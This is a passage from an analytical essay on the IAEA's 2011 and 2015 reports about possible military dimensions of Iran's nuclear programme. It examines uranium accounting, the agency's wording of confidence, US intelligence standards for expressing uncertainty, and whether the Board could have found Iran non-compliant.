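Iran sent the IAEA further information in a letter of 2 November 2011. By August 2012 the IAEA had reanalysed and remeasured the material, evaluated "clarifications and corrections" from Iran, and reduced its estimate of the gap, without giving a new figure. In 2014 it re-evaluated the case and assessed that the gap was within the uncertainties of accountancy and measurement.

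The Final Assessment describes the original finding as a possible discrepancy of "several kilogrammes". That is an odd description of 19.8 kg, so the phrase may refer to the reduced estimate. A smaller gap is easier to explain as measurement error, since a gap of 8 kg would need a standard error of only 4 kg, or 1.5% of the declared amount. But outsiders cannot repeat the test without knowing the revised gap and its standard error.

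The corrections also call for some caution, because an operator who already knows that the records are 19.8 kg too high has an incentive to look only for mistakes that shrink the gap. The IAEA evaluated what Iran sent and made new measurements of its own, which is the proper safeguard against this.

### Why an account within its margin of error does not show that Iran used no uranium

The laboratory mattered to the weapons investigation because member states had told the IAEA that the AMAD Plan had kilogram quantities of natural uranium metal available but had not used them. In the Final Assessment, the IAEA concluded that any nuclear material that may have been available under the AMAD Plan "would have been within the uncertainties" of accountancy and measurement.

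A hasty reader could take this to mean that the AMAD Plan had no nuclear material. It means that if the plan had any, the amount was too small for the accounts to reveal. Suppose that the standard error was 9.9 kg and that inspectors treated a shortfall as significant only above two standard errors, or 19.8 kg. The normal distribution then gives the chance that they would have raised the alarm:

| Uranium actually removed | Chance that the measured shortfall exceeds 19.8 kg |
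|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 5 kg | 7% |
| 10 kg | 16% |
| 20 kg | 51% |

Under these assumptions, inspectors would have missed the removal of 10 kg about five times out of six. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA assessed in 2025 that the laboratory had produced roughly that amount of undeclared uranium metal. The Permanent Mission of Iran denied any imbalance at the laboratory.

Ten kilograms of natural uranium is far too little for a weapon, since making a single core of highly enriched uranium takes thousands of kilograms. Accountancy is much better at detecting losses on that scale. But a few kilograms could be enough for a handful of experiments with small metal parts. The 2014 result therefore gives good assurance that the laboratory had not supplied the raw material for a bomb, but very little assurance about experiments.

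Some of the alleged work would not have affected the uranium accounts, so even perfect accounts could not have shown whether Iran had done it. The IAEA had information that Iran had done preparatory work, without nuclear material, for making uranium components, and had tested chemical processes on substitute materials to avoid contaminating the workplace. In September 2015 Iran said that it had done no metallurgical work specifically designed for nuclear devices, and refused to discuss similar work for other purposes.

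### The Gchine mine

A secret weapons programme would have needed uranium from outside the declared system, and the Gchine mine in southern Iran was a possible source. The IAEA had information that the mine might have supplied undeclared activities between 2000 and 2003. Iran declared the mine in April 2004, while it was applying the Additional Protocol, and gave the agency managed access in 2014.

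The IAEA assessed that the activities at the mine were consistent with what Iran had declared under its recent agreements. It also found that the mine could not have produced a substantial amount of nuclear material before 2006. The AMAD Plan had stopped in late 2003, so the mine cannot have been an important source of material for it.

This conclusion is firmer than the one about the laboratory, because it sets an upper limit on what Iran could have produced. The agency did not publish its reasoning, but the size of a mine's workings and waste heaps limits how much ore can have been extracted. Workings and heaps are also much harder to remove than a cylinder in a building. "No substantial amount" does not rule out a small amount, which would have been enough for experiments.

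The finding also covers only one source. Iran had a stockpile of imported uranium ore concentrate, some of which it was still feeding into its declared conversion plant in 2011. In December 2015 the IAEA said it had found no indications of an undeclared fuel cycle, meaning a separate, secret chain of plants to mine, convert and enrich uranium, beyond the activities Iran had belatedly declared. This broad statement counts in Iran's favour, since such a chain would be large and offer many chances of detection. But by then inspectors had been searching without the Additional Protocol for almost ten years.

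## How the two reports express degrees of confidence

Neither the 2011 report nor the Final Assessment defines the words the IAEA used to express its confidence in its claims. Readers have to infer from usage whether "assesses" is stronger than "indicates", and whether "no credible indications" means that no activity took place or only that none was detected. This affects how readers interpret the main conclusions, because the agency changed both its claims and the verbs it used to express them between 2011 and 2015.

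### A scale reconstructed from the wording

The agency seems to have chosen its wording with some care. The 2011 Annex's passage on the foreign explosives expert makes claims with three degrees of confidence. A member state "has informed" the IAEA that he had worked in a nuclear weapons programme. The agency had "strong indications" that his work had helped Iran, and it had been able "to verify" by three separate routes that he had been in the country.

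The table extends this ordering to both reports. The first five rows list positive claims from strongest to weakest, and the last three list negative claims.

| Phrase | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "has verified", "has established" | A fact that the agency checked | Two workshops named in the alleged studies documentation exist |
| "assesses" | An event or a property, in the agency's own judgement | Iran modelled a nuclear explosive device |
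| "strong indications" | Evidence that the agency found persuasive | The foreign expert's work helped Iran |
| "information indicates" | The content of the evidence | Iran carried out activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device |
| "has been informed" | The receipt of a claim | Kimia Maadan was a cover company |
| "has found no indications" | The result of looking | Work directly traceable to the supply network's weapon design |
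| "no credible indications" | The result of looking, leaving out any signs the agency did not believe | Weapon-related activity after 2009 |
| "has not received additional information" | The state of the file | Preparations for a nuclear test |

The reports use their strongest verbs for their narrowest findings. In 2015 the IAEA "established" that the Parchin cylinder was not in the building on one day in September, twelve years after the alleged tests. It also "verified" that two workshops existed, which it had already described in 2011 as "known to exist", although the visits also showed that the workshops matched the documents.

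The agency used "assesses" much more broadly. It applied the word to the finding that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device, to the much safer statement that Iran's detonators had relevant characteristics, and to the claim that any quantity of uranium available to the AMAD Plan would have been within measurement uncertainties. The word marks all three as the agency's own judgement, but readers cannot tell from it whether the agency was 60% or 95% sure of them.

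"Strong indications" is also easy to confuse with "strong indicators", which the IAEA used in 2011 to describe explosive tests involving nuclear material or substitutes for it. In that phrase, "strong" describes how clearly such tests would point to weapons work if they took place, not how good the evidence was that Iran had carried them out.

"Consistent with" has no fixed place in the ordering. Truthout's *IAEA's Final Report on Iran Nuclear Program Defends Discredited Parchin Cylinder Claims* calls the agency's use of it for the Parchin satellite images a "ploy". As a general complaint this is unfair, because investigators need a phrase for evidence that fits a claim without proving it. But the phrase leaves out how well the same images would fit a building with an innocent use, which is the more important half of the comparison.

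### The probability phrase the IAEA used for Syria

The agency could state a probability, as it did for Syria in May 2011, six months before the 2011 Annex. As restated in IAEA (2012), Amano's report concluded that a building destroyed in a 2007 attack was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Amano called this "the best assessment of the agency", according to UN News' *Syria ‘very likely’ had an unreported nuclear plant, UN agency chief says* (2011). The Board repeated the words "very likely" in its June 2011 resolution, reproduced in IAEA (2011).

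The agency was just as direct about what it did not know, writing that it was "unable to provide an assessment" of three other Syrian locations. Neither this phrase nor the earlier one appears in the Final Assessment on Iran.

The difference had a practical reason. The Syrian question concerned one building and had a yes-or-no answer, whereas the Iranian file covered 12 areas and about 20 years, so no single probability could have summed it up. The agency could still have given a probability for each area, or for particular events such as the large explosive experiment of 2003.

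### The 12 areas side by side

The last column of this table shows whether the agency's case for weapon-related work became stronger or weaker between the two reports.

| Area | 2011 wording | 2015 wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Programme management structure | Information "indicates" that a programme structure managed the work | "Assesses" that a structure "suitable for the coordination" of the work existed before the end of 2003 | Stronger up to 2003; no coordination found afterwards |
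| 2. Procurement activities | The agency uncovered or learned of purchases and attempts | Had "indications" of purchases and attempts; no information on any attempts after 2007 | Slightly weaker; no assessment |
| 3. Nuclear material acquisition | Documents "suggest" a project to secure uranium for secret enrichment | "Has not found indications" of an undeclared fuel cycle, beyond what Iran declared late | Weaker |
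| 4. Nuclear components for an explosive device | "Concerned" that Iran may have obtained advanced design information | "No indications" of work directly traceable to that information | Weaker; no judgement on other preparatory work |
| 5. Detonator development | "A matter of concern"; other uses exist, "albeit few" | "Characteristics relevant to" a device; "growing use" elsewhere | Weaker |
| 6. Initiation of high explosives | Information describes a large experiment in 2003; "strong indications" of expert help | Relevant technology with "a small number of alternative applications"; Iran "could have benefitted" from the expert | Stronger on the technology, weaker on the expert |
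| 7. Hydrodynamic experiments | Information "indicates" a test chamber at Parchin and dummy weapon parts | Information "does not support" Iran's account of the building | Stronger against Iran's account; no finding on tests |
| 8. Modelling and calculations | Information on studies in 2008 and 2009 is "of particular concern" | "Assesses" that Iran modelled a device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009 | Much stronger |
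| 9. Neutron initiator | Information on making capsules; Iran "may also have experimented" with them | One indicator "weaker than previously considered" | Weaker; no assessment |
| 10. Conducting a test | Iran "may have planned and undertaken" preparatory experiments | The same, with no additional information | None |
| 11. Integration into a missile | Studies "highly relevant to a nuclear weapon programme" | "Has verified" two workshops; nothing else new | Stronger on the workshops only |
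| 12. Fuzing, arming and firing system | Non-nuclear payloads able to explode in the air "could be ruled out" | Summary of the documents, with no additional information | Weaker by omission |

In 2011 the agency used the payload table to argue that the new warhead could only be nuclear. In 2015 it again described a "new spherical payload" for the Shahab 3 but neither repeated nor withdrew that argument, so it is unclear whether the agency still stood by it.

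The IAEA said its overall assessment was based on analysing "each of the 12 areas", but the assessment has no separate paragraph on procurement or the neutron initiator. The agency did cover test preparations and the firing system, if only to say that it had nothing new. Without a statement like the one on the three Syrian locations, readers cannot tell whether the agency was unable to reach a view on procurement and the initiator or reached one and left it out.

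### From "structured programme" to "coordinated effort"

In 2011 the IAEA wrote that its information "indicates" that the activities before the end of 2003 took place under a "structured programme". In 2015 it used a stronger verb, "assesses", but a weaker description of the activities, "a coordinated effort".

The main change in wording is from "indicates" in 2011 to "assesses" in 2015. In 2011 the agency judged its information to be "overall, credible" and reported what that information contained. In 2015 the agency itself concluded that weapon-related work had taken place, a claim it had previously attributed to its sources.

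The change from "programme" to "effort" weakens the claim, because a programme normally has an agreed aim, while people can coordinate several pieces of work without one. The agency did not explain the change. One possible reason is that Iran had confirmed much of the organisational structure while denying any programme "aimed at" a nuclear explosive device. The agency could support "coordinated" with facts that Iran accepted, but the aim remained in dispute.

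The main sentence of the 2015 report is also vaguer about who was responsible. In 2011 the agency wrote that the information indicated that "Iran has carried out" the activities, whereas in 2015 it wrote that they "were conducted in Iran". This may be only a difference in style, since the 2015 report also states that "Iran conducted" the computer modelling.

Commentators both strengthened and weakened the agency's wording. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work*, wrote that the agency had found a "coordinated" program to develop a nuclear weapon. This keeps the 2015 report's adjective but restores the 2011 report's noun, "program", and turns activities relevant to a weapon into an attempt to build one. RFE/RL (2015) reported that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, told the state news agency that the IAEA had alleged at most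 "some studies", and that even this was incorrect.

### "Feasibility and scientific studies"

Araqchi was referring to the IAEA's assessment that the activities had gone no further than "feasibility and scientific studies" and the gaining of some relevant skills and technical capabilities, but he left out the skills and capabilities. Working detonators and a tested system for setting off explosives at many points are both technical capabilities, so the assessment allows for more advanced work than the word "studies" suggests.

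The 2011 report had a different emphasis, listing work on an indigenous weapon design "including the testing of components". Both descriptions can be true, because engineers also test components in feasibility studies. But someone who read only the 2015 sentence would not guess that the file contained an account of a large explosive experiment with high-speed instruments.

The sentence is also surprisingly firm for a negative claim. It asserts that the work had not gone further, whereas on the fuel cycle and the supply network's design information the agency wrote only that it had found no indications. To know where a secret project stopped, an investigator has to have seen most of it, and the agency had called the modelling calculations it knew about "incomplete and fragmented". A statement that the agency had no indications of more advanced work would have been easier to defend.

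### Credible information and probable events

Information can be "credible" even when the event it describes is not "probable". If an honest engineer tells an inspector that there is a 40% chance that a former colleague carried on with the work, the information is credible, but it is more likely that the colleague stopped.

In its headline finding of 2011, the agency judged its information credible and said it indicated that some activities "may still be ongoing". The credibility of the information does not remove the uncertainty expressed by "may". Yet the subtitle of *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Henderson, 2011), published on the day of the report, described "credible" evidence of "continuing" work on a bomb. The analysis concluded that the debate should shift from whether Iran was developing a weapon to how to stop it.

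The word "overall" also leaves room for errors in individual items. If each of the 12 areas rested on one main claim, and each claim had an 80% chance of being true, most people would call the information credible overall. But on average two or three of the claims would be false, and if the errors were independent, the chance that all 12 were true would be only 7% (0.8^12). In practice, several areas depended on the same documents, so an error in one of them would tend to make errors in the others more likely.

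An analyst's confidence in a probability is separate from the probability itself. An analyst might give two events a 60% chance each, one based on twenty good sources and the other on a rumour. One new document could easily change the second estimate but would probably have little effect on the first. In *CIA Support to Policymakers*, a study of the 2007 US estimate on Iran, Treverton (2013) uses this difference to argue that analysts should state probabilities even when their confidence in them is low.

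### From "may still be ongoing" to "no credible indications"

In 2011 the agency said that activities "may still be ongoing", but by December 2015 it said it had "no credible indications" of relevant activities after 2009. The two statements are compatible, because activities may have been continuing in 2011 without the agency having any credible sign of them. The latest weapon-related work with a definite date in the 2011 Annex is the modelling from 2008 and 2009, so the agency may only have been allowing for the possibility that work it knew about had continued.

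A member state had reported a four-year programme on neutron sources starting around 2006, which would have run until about 2010, past the 2009 cut-off. The choice of 2009 suggests that the agency gave this report little weight, though "around 2006" is vague enough to allow for a programme that ended in 2009.

World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* reports that Amano told the Board the Final Assessment gave "clear answers" on whether Iran had engaged in relevant activities and whether it was still doing so. The answer to the first question is fairly clear. The agency answered the second with a statement about its own evidence rather than about what Iran was doing.

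Olli Heinonen, the former head of safeguards, made a similar point five days after the report came out, in the Belfer Center's *Reading the IAEA's Report on Possible Military Dimensions in Iran's Nuclear Program*. He wrote that the phrase could mean Iran had stopped after 2009. In "IAEA-speak", it could also mean that the agency had further information that had not passed its vetting, or that Iran had become better at keeping secrets. He had no evidence for one reading over another, but all three fit the words.

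### What finding nothing is worth

The lack of signs is more reassuring the more likely the agency was to see signs if the work had continued. For example, an observer might start with a 30% probability that Iran carried on with some weapon-related work after 2009. For simplicity, this example assumes that the agency would never have mistaken innocent activity for such work.

If the chance of detection was 50%, there are two ways for the agency to have found nothing. Iran may have continued and escaped notice, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. Or Iran may have stopped, which has a probability of 70%. The probability that work continued is then 15 out of 85, or 17.6%. The same calculation with other chances of detection gives these results:

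| Chance of detecting continued work | Probability that work continued, after finding no signs |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25.5% |
| 50% | 17.6% |
| 90% | 4.1% |

With good detection, finding nothing almost settles the question. With poor detection, it barely changes the starting estimate.

In the 2011 Annex, the IAEA wrote that it believed it had a "good understanding" of Iran's activities before the end of 2003, but that its ability to form an equally good understanding of later activities "is reduced" because it had less information. The Final Assessment does not repeat this caveat, although its conclusion about the years after 2009 depends on how well the agency could detect such activities. Iran was also not applying the Additional Protocol at any time in those years.

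The kind of work also affects where a finding belongs in the table. An undeclared fuel cycle would be hard to hide, so the agency's failure to find one belongs nearer the bottom. Its failure to find modelling after 2009 belongs nearer the top, because a few physicists with a computer need almost nothing that a satellite or an inspector could see.

Requiring indications to be "credible" lowers the chance of detection further, because a sign of continued work has to reach the agency and then pass its vetting. If continued work had a 50% chance of producing a sign that reached the agency, and that sign had a 60% chance of passing, the chance of detection would be 30%. Finding no credible indications would then lower the probability that work continued only from 30% to 23%. Strict vetting protects the agency from forgeries, but it also makes "no credible indications" weaker evidence that work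 had stopped.

Finally, intelligence often arrives late. US agencies took about four years to conclude that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and Treverton notes that they were not sure they would quickly detect a restart. In December 2015, the lack of signs of weapons work was therefore better evidence about 2010 than about 2014.

The phrase "has not received additional information" supports an even weaker inference. On test preparations and the firing system, the agency reported no inspection or other search that could count in Iran's favour by finding nothing. The lack of new information therefore leaves the 2011 evidence about as strong as it was.

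### The 2007 US estimate

The US intelligence agencies had dealt with some of the same questions in a November 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, which defined its levels of confidence. "High confidence" generally meant that a judgement rested on high-quality information or that the question allowed a solid answer. "Moderate confidence" meant that the information was credible and plausible, but not of high enough quality or well enough corroborated for high confidence. "Low confidence" meant that the information was questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that the agencies had significant concerns about the sources.

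In the main judgements, which Treverton reproduces, the agencies had high confidence that Iranian military entities had been working "under government direction to develop nuclear weapons" until the autumn of 2003, and that Iran then halted the programme. They had only moderate confidence that it had not restarted by mid-2007. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council, which oversees the estimates, dissented only on the extent of the halt. Because of gaps in the intelligence, they had only moderate confidence that it covered the entire programme.

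On the years before 2003, the estimate went further than the IAEA's Final Assessment did eight years later, because it stated the purpose of the work and who had directed it. On the later years, it stated its limits more clearly, marking its judgement about a restart as weaker than its judgement about the halt. The Final Assessment also uses different wording for the two periods, but it does not rank the two claims by confidence.

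In the estimate, the US agencies used "might" and "may" when they could not assess how likely something was. If the IAEA meant the same by "may" in its 2011 report, the statement that "some may still be ongoing" did not indicate how likely this was.

People misread the estimate even though it defined its terms. They focused on the opening clause about the halt and overlooked the rest, including a judgement in the same sentence that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" excluded Iran's declared enrichment work, which was the main target of US policy. Iran's president called the estimate a "great victory", and George W. Bush wrote that the momentum for new sanctions faded. The confidence levels were clear enough, but they could not correct the misunderstanding about which activities had stopped.

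### The US standard for expressing uncertainty

The reforms behind the 2007 definitions followed the failed US estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002, which preceded the 2003 invasion. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence analysts were expressing uncertainty properly.

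ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, attaches percentages to seven terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

By this scale, continued work after 2009 would be rated "unlikely" if the chance of detecting it was 20%, "very unlikely" if it was 50%, and "almost no chance" if it was 90%. The IAEA's phrase "no credible indications" could apply in all three cases.

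Analysts also must not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can confuse the two. In the 2007 estimate, the agencies assessed "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable material. This means that the import was more likely than not but the evidence was poor. A hurried reader could easily take it to mean that the import was improbable.

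The directive also requires analysts to explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. The 2007 estimate did this with a table comparing its conclusions with those of 2005. The IAEA's Final Assessment has no such comparison. The agency marked a few changes, such as the corrected location of the 2003 experiment and the weaker neutron indicator, but not the change from "programme" to "effort" or from "strong indications" to "could have benefitted".

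### Legal standards of proof

A court usually asks whether the evidence passes a threshold rather than stating a probability. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, writes that the usual threshold in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, meaning that a claim is more likely true than false. The criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, is much higher.

When the IAEA "assesses" that something happened, it presumably considers this more likely than not. If so, its finding on computer modelling meets the civil standard of proof. When the agency writes that "information indicates" something happened, it does not commit itself to the view that this is more likely than not.

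The Board can act when the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, which is a different kind of test. Carlson explains that the negotiators of the safeguards agreements chose this wording because they doubted that inspectors could ever prove diversion. The test can be met even when diversion is improbable. If an observer put the probability of diversion at 25%, a claim of diversion would fail on the balance of probabilities, but the agency could hardly say it had verified that there was none.

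This does not allow the Board to treat every gap in its knowledge as proof of guilt. Carlson adds that the Board needs enough evidence to conclude reasonably that diversion is more likely than not, and that the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation a state offers. But when a state has failed to declare material or activities, the state must show that the failure had nothing to do with diversion.

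In practice the IAEA's Board of Governors has not required proof. Peter Jenkins, in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*, reviews five earlier findings of non-compliance and concludes that Board members were content with evidence, "or even just grounds for suspicion". An international commission cited in the same paper complained in 2009 that the IAEA had set a higher standard than its own agreements required. Jenkins and the commission could both be right about different cases, since the Board does not publish a standard or explain how its evidence meets one. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* warns that people may take a finding of non-compliance as definitive proof of a secret weapons programme.

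All these tests concern nuclear material, so they apply much better to the uranium accounts than to the detonators or the computer models. For most of the 12 areas, the agency had no legal threshold that its findings had to meet, which may partly explain why it often described its evidence but rarely stated how certain it was.

### Whether the IAEA should use an explicit scale

The main argument for a scale is that readers would stop inventing their own. Henderson, Araqchi, and Chin and Lincy each replaced the agency's wording with something more definite, and nothing in the documents ruled their versions out. They might have done so anyway for political reasons, but a defined term would have made the change easier to point out. A scale would also let outsiders check later whether events the agency called "very likely" had usually happened.

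However, numerical probabilities can imply more knowledge than anyone has. Nobody could have justified choosing 25% over 15% as the probability that work continued after 2009. US practice is also less settled than the directive implies. Treverton cites a review of 379 declassified estimates, only one of which set out several possible outcomes and gave each a rough probability.

Giving numerical probabilities would create problems for the IAEA that a national intelligence service does not have. The agency reports to 35 governments, which could argue over whether a 70% probability was enough to act on, and the state under investigation would point to the other 30%. Publishing a probability for undetected work would also reveal roughly how well the agency thinks it can detect such work, which would help a government trying to hide it.

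Amano defended the existing approach in December 2015, telling the Board that the assessment was "factual, technically sound and balanced" and that he had set out the methodology, according to the IAEA. In the two-paragraph methodology section, the agency explains that it analysed all its information for each area and considered the "nature, amount and coherence" of the whole over time. It does not explain there how sure the analysts had to be before they wrote "assesses".

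The objections to percentages are strong, but they apply much less to defined terms. Without giving numbers or exposing sources, the agency could have defined the few phrases it already used to express confidence, ended its assessment of each of the 12 areas with either a judgement or a statement that it could not reach one, and repeated its 2011 caveat about the years after 2003.

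## Why the file was closed without a finding on compliance

On 15 December 2015, thirteen days after Amano issued the Final Assessment, the Board of Governors responded by adopting a resolution by consensus, the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015). The six powers behind the JCPOA had drafted it, and only two of its 14 paragraphs deal directly with the Final Assessment.

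In the first of these paragraphs, the Board "notes" the report without endorsing or disputing its findings. The neutral verb looks deliberate, because elsewhere in the resolution the Board "welcomes" Iran's commitments under the JCPOA. In the next paragraph, the Board notes that all the Road-map activities had taken place on schedule and that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". Since "this" refers to the completed schedule, the Board's stated reason for closing the item was that the process had ended. It did not mention the quality of Iran's answers.

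The Board also decided to end the provisions of 12 resolutions adopted between September 2003 and September 2012, once the Director General reported that Iran had taken its first steps under the JCPOA. He did so in January 2016. The resolutions included the 2005 finding of non-compliance and the 2006 decision to report Iran to the Security Council. Ending their provisions did not reverse their findings, and the Board did not say whether Iran had returned to compliance.

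Iran was to stay on the Board's agenda for up to ten years under a new heading, the JCPOA. The Board asked the Director General to report every quarter, and at any time if he had reasonable grounds to believe there was "an issue of concern".

### Four meanings of "closed"

Saying that the IAEA "closed the file" could mean that Iran had answered the agency's questions, that the agency had cleared Iran, that the agreed procedure was over, or that the Board had taken the subject off its agenda.

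Iran had not answered all the questions. The Final Assessment has no new information on several areas and contradicts Iran's account of the Parchin building. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* generously describes Iran's answers as incomplete but sufficient for the agency to address the inquiry. Findlay (2016) points out in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* that the Board did not declare all the issues resolved.

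The Board did not say whether Iran's nuclear programme had always been peaceful, and the Secretariat had just assessed that weapon-related work took place in Iran. Iranian leaders nevertheless said that the IAEA had cleared Iran. The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work* (2015) reports that President Hassan Rouhani said in a televised speech the next day that the IAEA and the Board had both admitted that Iran had never left its peaceful path.

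The resolution fits the two procedural meanings much better. The UK government's *Foreign Secretary welcomes independent assessment of Iran nuclear capabilities* explains that Iran had done everything the Road-map required, which allowed the Board to close its consideration of "this specific issue".

It was unclear whether the resolution ended the Secretariat's work as well as the Board's. The text closes only the Board's "consideration", but the US ambassador, Henry Ensher, told the Board that the aim was to end the Secretariat's efforts on possible military dimensions too. Findlay found the aim of ending the Secretariat's efforts extraordinary. When the IAEA reports unresolved issues, it normally indicates that it will keep trying to verify them, but the Final Assessment contained no such statement. The Secretariat could still follow up new information, but it had stopped pursuing questions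 it had not settled.

### Whether research without nuclear material breaches a safeguards agreement

Could the Board have found Iran in breach if it had wanted to? The argument that it could not has five steps:

1. A safeguards agreement covers nuclear material.
2. Much of the alleged work, such as the computer modelling and the missile studies, used none.
3. That work therefore did not breach Iran's safeguards agreement.
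4. Article II of the NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and research is not manufacture.
5. Even if some research does count as manufacture, the IAEA has no authority to rule on Article II.

Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, reads the IAEA's powers more narrowly than most. In an exchange reproduced in *IAEA Legal Standards* (Ford 2012), he argued that the agency may check only whether Iran has diverted the material it declared. On this view, the agency exceeded its powers when it investigated weapons work and published the 2011 Annex, and Iran was in full compliance all along.

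Joyner's opponents rely on the same article of Iran's safeguards agreement, which gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities, for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that none goes into weapons. Joyner stresses the purpose, while Christopher Ford, a former US arms control official, stresses "all", since the IAEA cannot ensure that safeguards cover all the material if it looks only at what a state has declared. In a later reply, New Paradigms Forum's *IAEA Legal Standards*, Ford adds that the agency has had this task since Iran's agreement took effect in 1974, even when it lacked the tools for it. Andreas Persbo, a verification specialist who also took part in the exchange, cites another article, under which the IAEA is meant to detect diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have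 to show where missing material went.

The IAEA often cited the Board's statements that the agency must verify completeness. Joyner responds in *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (Arms Control Law, 2013) that the Board consisted of 35 of the IAEA's 162 members at the time and that nobody had given it the power to interpret the agreements. Each agreement is a treaty between the IAEA and one state, and one party to a treaty cannot settle its meaning alone. The Board's 1995 decision on the subject said that the safeguards system "should be designed" to verify completeness, but Joyner thinks this referred to the Additional Protocol, which was still in preparation.

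This is a reasonable objection to treating the Board as the final authority, but it does not show that the narrow reading is correct. If the IAEA could check only declared material, a state could run a secret enrichment plant and the agency would have to report full compliance. States have not understood the agreements that way. When a researcher at Utrecht University pointed out that even Iran cited the Board's records on this question, Joyner replied that the governments' lawyers were advising them badly.

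Heinonen, Albright and Kittrie (2012), in *Understanding the IAEA's Mandate in Iran*, call arguments of this kind "patently false", and dangerous because they might make Iran less likely to comply. The danger is irrelevant to whether the arguments are false, since an inconvenient reading of a treaty can still be correct. Ford and Persbo make better arguments, based on the text.

But they establish only that the IAEA may look into weapon research, not that the research is a breach. Persbo borrows former Director General Hans Blix's comparison of the IAEA to a tax inspector, who checks that a return is correct and sometimes also that it is complete. An inspector who notices a new yacht may ask how the owner paid for it, but owning a yacht is not tax evasion. Similarly, work on an implosion device gives the IAEA a good reason to look for undeclared uranium, but if there is none, the work has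 not broken the rules on declaring material. The third step of the argument holds, even though Joyner's version of the first does not.

ElBaradei had taken the middle position that the agency's authority over weapons work was limited unless there was "some nexus to nuclear material". The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, adds that the IAEA can ask for access to a site without such a link, but that member states disagree over how far its right of access goes.

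Iran would also have breached its duty to report nuclear material if it had used undeclared uranium in a test at Parchin or in a neutron source, whatever the purpose. The IAEA could not establish whether it had. The evidence consisted of two uranium particles from a renovated building and a laboratory's uranium accounts, which had a margin of error so large that several kilograms could have gone undetected.

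Safeguards agreements also require cooperation, so the Board could also have considered finding Iran non-compliant for failing to cooperate. *Handling Iran's Weaponization File* (Hibbs and Persbo, 2014) recounts that in March 2011 the United States told the Board that Iran was in "serious non-compliance" on six grounds, including its refusal to cooperate over possible military dimensions. The ground-clearing at Parchin would have supported this charge well. By December 2015, however, the IAEA had recorded that Iran had done everything on the Road-map's schedule, which made the charge harder to justify. The Board did rely on a failure to cooperate when it found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, but that dispute concerned undeclared nuclear material.

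The Security Council's resolutions gave Iran a further duty to cooperate, and Ford regards Iran's refusals as violations of the UN Charter. The first of these resolutions dates from 2006, so they could make it unlawful for Iran to refuse in 2011 to answer questions about its detonators, but hardly to have developed them in 2002.

### Whether the work counted as "manufacture"

Under a broad reading of Article II, compliance depends on why a state did something. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, explained this reading to a Senate committee in 1968, before the United States ratified the treaty. Foster said that facts indicating that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance". His examples were building a prototype and producing components that could be relevant only to such a device. Other activities could also count,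 and the United States thought a complete definition impossible.

In 2005 the US State Department applied this approach to Iran. It considered the programme's size, its lack of a good economic reason and almost 20 years of secrecy, and concluded that Iran was trying to manufacture nuclear weapons in violation of Article II. The Congressional Research Service notes that some experts reject the idea that apparent intentions can establish a violation.

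The narrow reading requires a state to have started making something. Arms Control Law's *Technical and Diplomatic Analysis of the IAEA PMD Report* (2015), another post by Joyner, responds to the analyst Jeffrey Lewis, who had read the Final Assessment as saying plainly that Iran tried to build a nuclear weapon before 2003. Joyner found it more reasonable to say that Iran had sought the ability to build one in case its leaders later decided to. He pointed out that the IAEA had found no diverted material and no work beyond feasibility and scientific studies.

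Foster's examples are hard to match with what the IAEA found in 2015. The agency judged some of the computer modelling to be specific to nuclear explosives, but calculations are not prototypes or components. The detonators are components, but they have other uses. The alleged capsules for a neutron source and the hemispherical explosive charge that Iran was said to have fired in 2003 fit best, but the IAEA made no finding that either had existed. It also avoided saying what the "coordinated effort" was for. The 2007 US estimate, which did state a purpose, would support a finding of a violation much more directly.

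Better evidence could have solved only part of this problem. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that the work before 2004 took place and 80% sure that, if it did, its purpose was a weapon. The observer also thinks there is a 50% chance that Article II covers research of this kind. The probability of a violation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%, which falls short of the balance of probabilities. Even a full confession, which would raise the first two figures to 100%, would raise the probability of a violation only to 50%.

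The JCPOA's negotiators addressed the gap for the future in Section T, which restricts research and other activities that could lead to a nuclear explosive device. *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Blanc, 2017) counts the section among the deal's most innovative elements. There was evidently some doubt about whether such research was already prohibited, but Section T does not prove that it had been legal, since negotiators often restate an existing duty to remove doubt.

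### Who could have made a finding

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out the procedure for safeguards breaches. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Statute uses "shall" for these steps, so they are formally mandatory.

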